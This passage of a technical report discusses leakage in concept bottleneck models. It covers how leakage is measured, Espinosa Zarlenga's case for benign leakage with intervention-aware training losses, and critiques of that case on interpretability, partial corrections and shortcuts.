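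When someone intervenes, the weights change to 0, 0 and 3, and the label depends on the concepts alone. The correction is in effect applied to a different model from the one that made the original prediction, which explains why first corrections can lower accuracy. With a concept list that matched the labelling rule, accuracy fell from 87.3% before any corrections to 85.0% after up to one true correction per robot.

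The researchers also retrained the model without its two concept losses. Accuracy before corrections rose by about eight points on average over four runs. Because the model predicted labels better without having learned the concepts, it was clearly not using the concepts to predict them.

This model is the clearest example of a low leakage score alongside an open bypass. It had the lowest scores in the table by a wide margin, yet its normal predictions depended least on its concepts. CTL and ICL measure only what the concept values contain, so they don't measure information that reaches the prediction through the class network, whose path bypasses those values.

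The bypass cannot fully explain the low scores, though *Measuring What Matters* gives it as the reason. The CBM's concept predictor was trained without any label loss, so its training did not reward leakage either, yet its CTL was about 30 times as high. The search for the lowest energy may push concept values close to 0 or 1, which would leave less room for small differences. CTL also treats a badly learned concept as free of leakage, because it sets negative differences to zero.

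### Testing a measure on known leakage

Nobody knows the true amount of leakage in a trained network, so Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial concept values. They generated inputs with 500 or 2,500 features. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the rest made up the leak, which the researchers added to the concepts' raw scores. The label depended on both the true concepts and the leak. A good measure should fall as b rises, because fewer features are left for the leak.

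The measure estimates I(Y; Ĉ | C) with two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second also receives the model's predicted concepts. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on 30 levels of leakage, with between 500 and 10,000 examples. Estimates from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, followed the known leakage most reliably. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. A random forest, which averages trees trained separately, often gave negative estimates and hardly responded to changes in leakage, especially with noisy data and few examples.

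A negative estimate means the classifier with more information made worse predictions on new data, which can happen when it overfits the extra inputs. A result near zero from a poor classifier is therefore no evidence that a model is free of leakage.

The test checks whether the estimates fall when leakage falls, but not whether their size is right. In a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs, estimated leakage also fell as λ rose, consistent with the results of Parisini and colleagues.

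### What a score on concept values can distinguish

Even a perfect estimate of I(Y; Ĉ | C) would miss the energy-based model's bypass, because it too measures leakage only through the concept values. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that future work could close this gap by replacing the concept values with the label predictor's output. The measure would then quantify how much information the predicted label contains about the true label beyond what the true concepts provide, whichever path that information took.

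With an incomplete concept list and accurate estimates, one would expect these results:

| Outcome | Score on raw concept values | Score on the values passed on | Score on the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Low | Low | Low |
| Withheld | High | Low | Low |
| Relocated to another path | Low | Low | High |

A score on raw concept values can thus distinguish a method that removes leaked information from one that only withholds it, but not from one that moves it elsewhere. A score on hard concepts cannot distinguish any of the three. The Uncertainty Reduction Ratio and the impurity scores have the same limit because they also examine only the concept values.

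Scoring the predicted label can detect leakage only when the true concepts leave some uncertainty about the label. If the concepts fully determine the label, as CUB's voted attributes do, the score would be zero even if the model bypassed the concepts for every prediction. Detecting the bypass would then require giving the model false concept values, as in the random-concept tests by Zabounidis and colleagues.

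## The case for allowing some leakage

Most researchers cited so far treat leakage as a fault to remove or contain. Espinosa Zarlenga, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a CBM with an incomplete concept list needs some leakage, and that the leakage can be harmless if people can still correct the model's concepts.

He first argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept that a task will require. If the list lacks "scales", a model that uses only the list can't reliably recognise reptiles. Automatically generated lists don't solve the problem, because models built on them are still less accurate than ordinary networks. He also assumes, citing user studies, that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy, such as the one minimal CBMs showed on MPI3D. If so,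 the label predictor must receive information from outside the list.

His main test uses CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained soft CBM identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while a hybrid CBM, which is a soft CBM with a side channel, reached 73.3%. Missing concepts explain only part of this gap. Marcou and colleagues got far higher accuracy from the true values of 22 concepts, so the model without leakage falls short largely because it mispredicts the concepts it has. The list of nine concepts for their animal photographs is more clearly incomplete, since an ordinary network reached 92.5% accuracy, about 16 points more than a linear classifier given the true concepts.

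### What makes leakage benign

Espinosa Zarlenga divides what the model passes on into a part that a correction overwrites and a remainder, R, that it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, the remainder is the side channel. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder holds all the information about the label that the input has and the true concepts lack.
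- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i that a correction overwrites, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. C̄ᵢ should add as much about the label to the rest of what the model passes on as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The earlier toy problem, with two concepts on the list and a third left off, shows why he needs both. A side channel can remove the remaining uncertainty about the label by holding either the third concept or the label itself. But if it holds the label, the concept values add no information about it, which violates localisation.

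The formula for localisation is not quite right even when the side channel holds exactly the third concept, which is the case the definition should describe. In that case, each listed concept's value adds 0.5 bits to the rest, whereas the true concept adds only 0.31 bits to the other listed one, so the two sides of the formula are not equal.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual loss:

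total loss = label loss + λ_c · concept loss + λ_int · L_int, with L_int = E[ℓ(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

The notation g(x | C := c) means the concept predictor's output with every concept set to its true value, and ℓ is the label loss. For each training image, the program makes a normal prediction, replaces all the concepts with their true values, leaves the remainder unchanged, and runs the label predictor again. This added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

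If corrections leave the label predictor with exactly the true concepts and the remainder, the lowest possible value of L_int is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The true concepts fix H(Y | C), so training can lower this value only by putting more label information into R. The loss therefore rewards leakage through the remainder, which this report calls relocation. In an ordinary soft CBM, which has no remainder, the loss term only trains the label predictor on true concepts, as independent training does.

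L_int does not enforce localisation, since in the toy problem it is zero whether the side channel holds the third concept or the label. Espinosa Zarlenga instead relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. He argues that using a concept value that training already supplies should be simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

In one experiment that supports this idea, an ordinary network was trained without any concept loss, but 22 of its units were overwritten with true concept values when L_int was computed. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units' own values came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

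### Results and weak cases

He first disputes the claim that leakage ruins interventions. On the 22-concept CUB list, leakage damaged interventions in only some models. Several leaky models responded to corrections about as well as the independent CBM or better. These included probabilistic CBMs, hybrid CBMs with small side channels, and concept embedding models trained with random corrections. Others hardly responded at all, including jointly trained CBMs with raw scores and hybrid CBMs with 500 unnamed units.

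Adding L_int made the unresponsive models respond to corrections, often without lowering label or concept accuracy. The hybrid CBM with 73.3% accuracy, which had 500 unnamed units, was trained with L_int. Its average concept AUC was 0.937, against 0.939 for the independent CBM. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, so the side channel was supplying information that those concepts didn't contain.

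Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the tests on four more tasks: CUB with all 312 attributes, CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts, the animal photographs with nine concepts, and SUN, a set of photographs of 717 kinds of scene. Models whose leaked information survives corrections became highly responsive on all of them. Two cases show the limits of the loss:

- On the animal photographs, the jointly trained soft CBM was more accurate than the independent one before any corrections, but its accuracy fell as corrections began. Its leaked information sits in the concept values, so corrections erase it.
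- SUN has only about 20 photographs per class, which a large side channel can memorise. L_int would then be close to zero on the training data even if the label predictor ignored the concepts. To prevent this, he also tested models that switched off 75% of the side-channel units at random during training.

Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, found that the same kind of loss raised accuracy before corrections from 64.4% to 68.2% on the short CUB list. On the animal photographs, that accuracy barely changed, at 91.9% without the loss and 91.8% with it.

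### His replies on interpretability and safety

The second claim is that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that researchers rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and that leaky models can do well on the usual proxies for it, such as concept accuracy and response to corrections.

For each species, he also compared the five largest label-predictor weights in the hybrid CBM with those in the independent CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without L_int, only 2.01 matched. He concluded that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does.

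The largest weights don't show how much the side channel contributes, though. Suppose five concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.05. The concepts have the five largest weights but contribute only 10 points, while the side channel contributes 25. The two models predict concepts almost equally well, yet the hybrid's species accuracy is 26 percentage points higher, and that gain probably comes from the side channel.

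His remaining reply is that partial explanations are useful, and that no CBM can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. The second claim confuses the bird's species with the model's prediction. An incomplete list cannot fully explain why a bird is a crow, but if a hard CBM's label predictor learned from true concepts and receives only concept values as input, those values do account for its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

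Espinosa Zarlenga concedes more on safety. A leaky model may learn shortcuts, which are cues that happen to go with the label in the training data, and shortcuts can make it unfair or unreliable elsewhere. He considers this concern legitimate but common to all neural networks, and does not try to disprove it. His conference slides likewise express doubts only about the claims on interventions and interpretability. In earlier work, he and his colleagues found that leaked information can stop corrections from helping on unfamiliar inputs, a problem they called leakage poisoning.

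The fact that shortcuts occur in all networks is a weak reason to disregard them in concept bottleneck models. Restricting the label predictor to named concepts closes one route for shortcuts, and adding a side channel reopens it.

### When people correct only some concepts

L_int trains the model for the case in which someone corrects every concept. A doctor with a hundred concepts on the screen will probably check a few. Verghese and colleagues, again including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied this case. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

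η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average label loss after correcting S, with the side channel unchanged, and R(∅) is the loss before any correction. Endpoint harm means that η is positive after all corrections, and partial harm that it is positive after only some.

One proof that correct concept values can do harm uses a risk score that adds 1 point for fever, which is on the concept list, and 10 points for internal bleeding, which is not. The model gets fever wrong in 1% of patients. Its side channel records only whether the model's fever value differs from the true bleeding status, and the label predictor works out bleeding from that record and the fever value. When a nurse corrects a wrong fever value, the label predictor gets bleeding wrong, so an error of 1 point becomes an error of 10. The average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

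Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of one. But the share of wrong scores stays at 1%, so the harm lies in the size of the errors, which accuracy would not measure. Training with L_int would also discourage this code, since recording bleeding directly gives a lower loss once the fever values are true. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The theorem therefore limits his definition more than his training method.

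The experiments bear on the method. In synthetic data with five listed concepts, the researchers tested all 120 orders of correction. Without special training, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. L_int removed the average endpoint harm but not the partial harm. They then added a second term:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

The program picks a random set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i, and penalises the model if correcting i as well raises the label loss. This penalty term can adjust the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. Together, the two terms cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

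As reported earlier, most of the sampled orders on CUB still included a harmful step under L_int alone, but a step counted as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. The largest rise per model averaged 0.0054, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. L_mono reduced that average to 0.0004. Some of the harm may also come from the corrections, since they used the labels for individual photographs, each from a single crowdworker.

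These results support training on corrected concepts but show that L_int cannot guarantee each correction helps. Even if the average harm were zero, some patients could still be harmed, because corrections that help many people can offset ones that hurt a few.

### What good responses to corrections leave open

The strongest objection to benign leakage is that, although corrections work, most predictions receive none, and a person who reads the concept values in those cases can't tell what the prediction is based on. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond very well to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information about the label.

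They also define two kinds of interpretability, which answers the complaint about untestable claims. A prediction has representation interpretability if it comes only from units with meanings people can understand. It has functional interpretability if people can follow how the model combines those units, for example in a linear layer. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM meets the functional criterion because its label predictor is linear, but its 500 unnamed units violate the representation criterion. The Sidechannel Independence Score they propose could measure the size of that violation.

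In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues had in effect already tested a close relative of L_int, because they trained their label predictor on true concepts together with a side channel. On CIFAR-100, their model without a further remedy gained 12 points when given true concepts, so by the usual standard it responds to corrections. But it lost only one point when given random concepts, so its label came almost entirely from the side channel. The preference for simple solutions did not produce localisation in this model.

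Tests with false values are therefore more informative than true corrections alone, but also limited. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a model that gained more from true values and lost more from false ones than a concept embedding model did. The paper treats this result as evidence of responsiveness, which is consistent with less bypassing of the concepts, but not as a direct measurement of leakage.

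Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary, but argue that nobody can call it benign without knowing where the extra information comes from. That source is hard to establish on CUB. Classifiers given the true concepts for each photograph, without majority voting, identified at most 37.5% of the birds. Corrections with voted values, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's CUB tests, therefore give the model more information about the species than a single photograph's annotations would. Saralajew and colleagues also found that covering the relevant body part in the photographs barely changed a concept embedding model's concept scores. If a beak score depends on the whole bird, someone who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the label predictor different information from what the score normally carries.

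Espinosa Zarlenga thinks his case is strongest for automatically generated concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, the accuracy of a CBM trained on robot concepts labelled by CLIP fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when the researchers corrected its concepts. Intervening with the models' own rounded predictions caused a similar drop, so the models had been relying on leaked information that any intervention erased. They were not trained with his loss, L_int, so the result shows the danger of uncontrolled leakage but not whether L_int would have prevented the drop.

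### Disagreements about evidence and about purpose

Part of this dispute is about facts. There is already good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions. It is still unclear whether L_int makes a model rely on its concepts when nobody corrects them. Researchers could find out by giving models trained with L_int the concepts from another image, or by replacing the side channel's values with a constant.

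*Measuring What Matters* describes two uses for a CBM. In decision support, an expert checks the concepts, and the model is worth having if it outperforms an ordinary network with those checks. In automation, the model handles routine cases, and a person verifies a few concepts in the uncertain ones. Both uses should be judged by how well the model and the person perform together, and leaked information can improve that performance if it survives corrections.

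A bank that must tell applicants why it refused a loan needs a model whose listed concepts explain its decisions. Suppose the model lists income and missed payments as concepts, while a side channel picks up the applicant's postcode. The model may be accurate and respond properly when an applicant corrects her income, but she would not learn from the listed concepts that her postcode counted against her.
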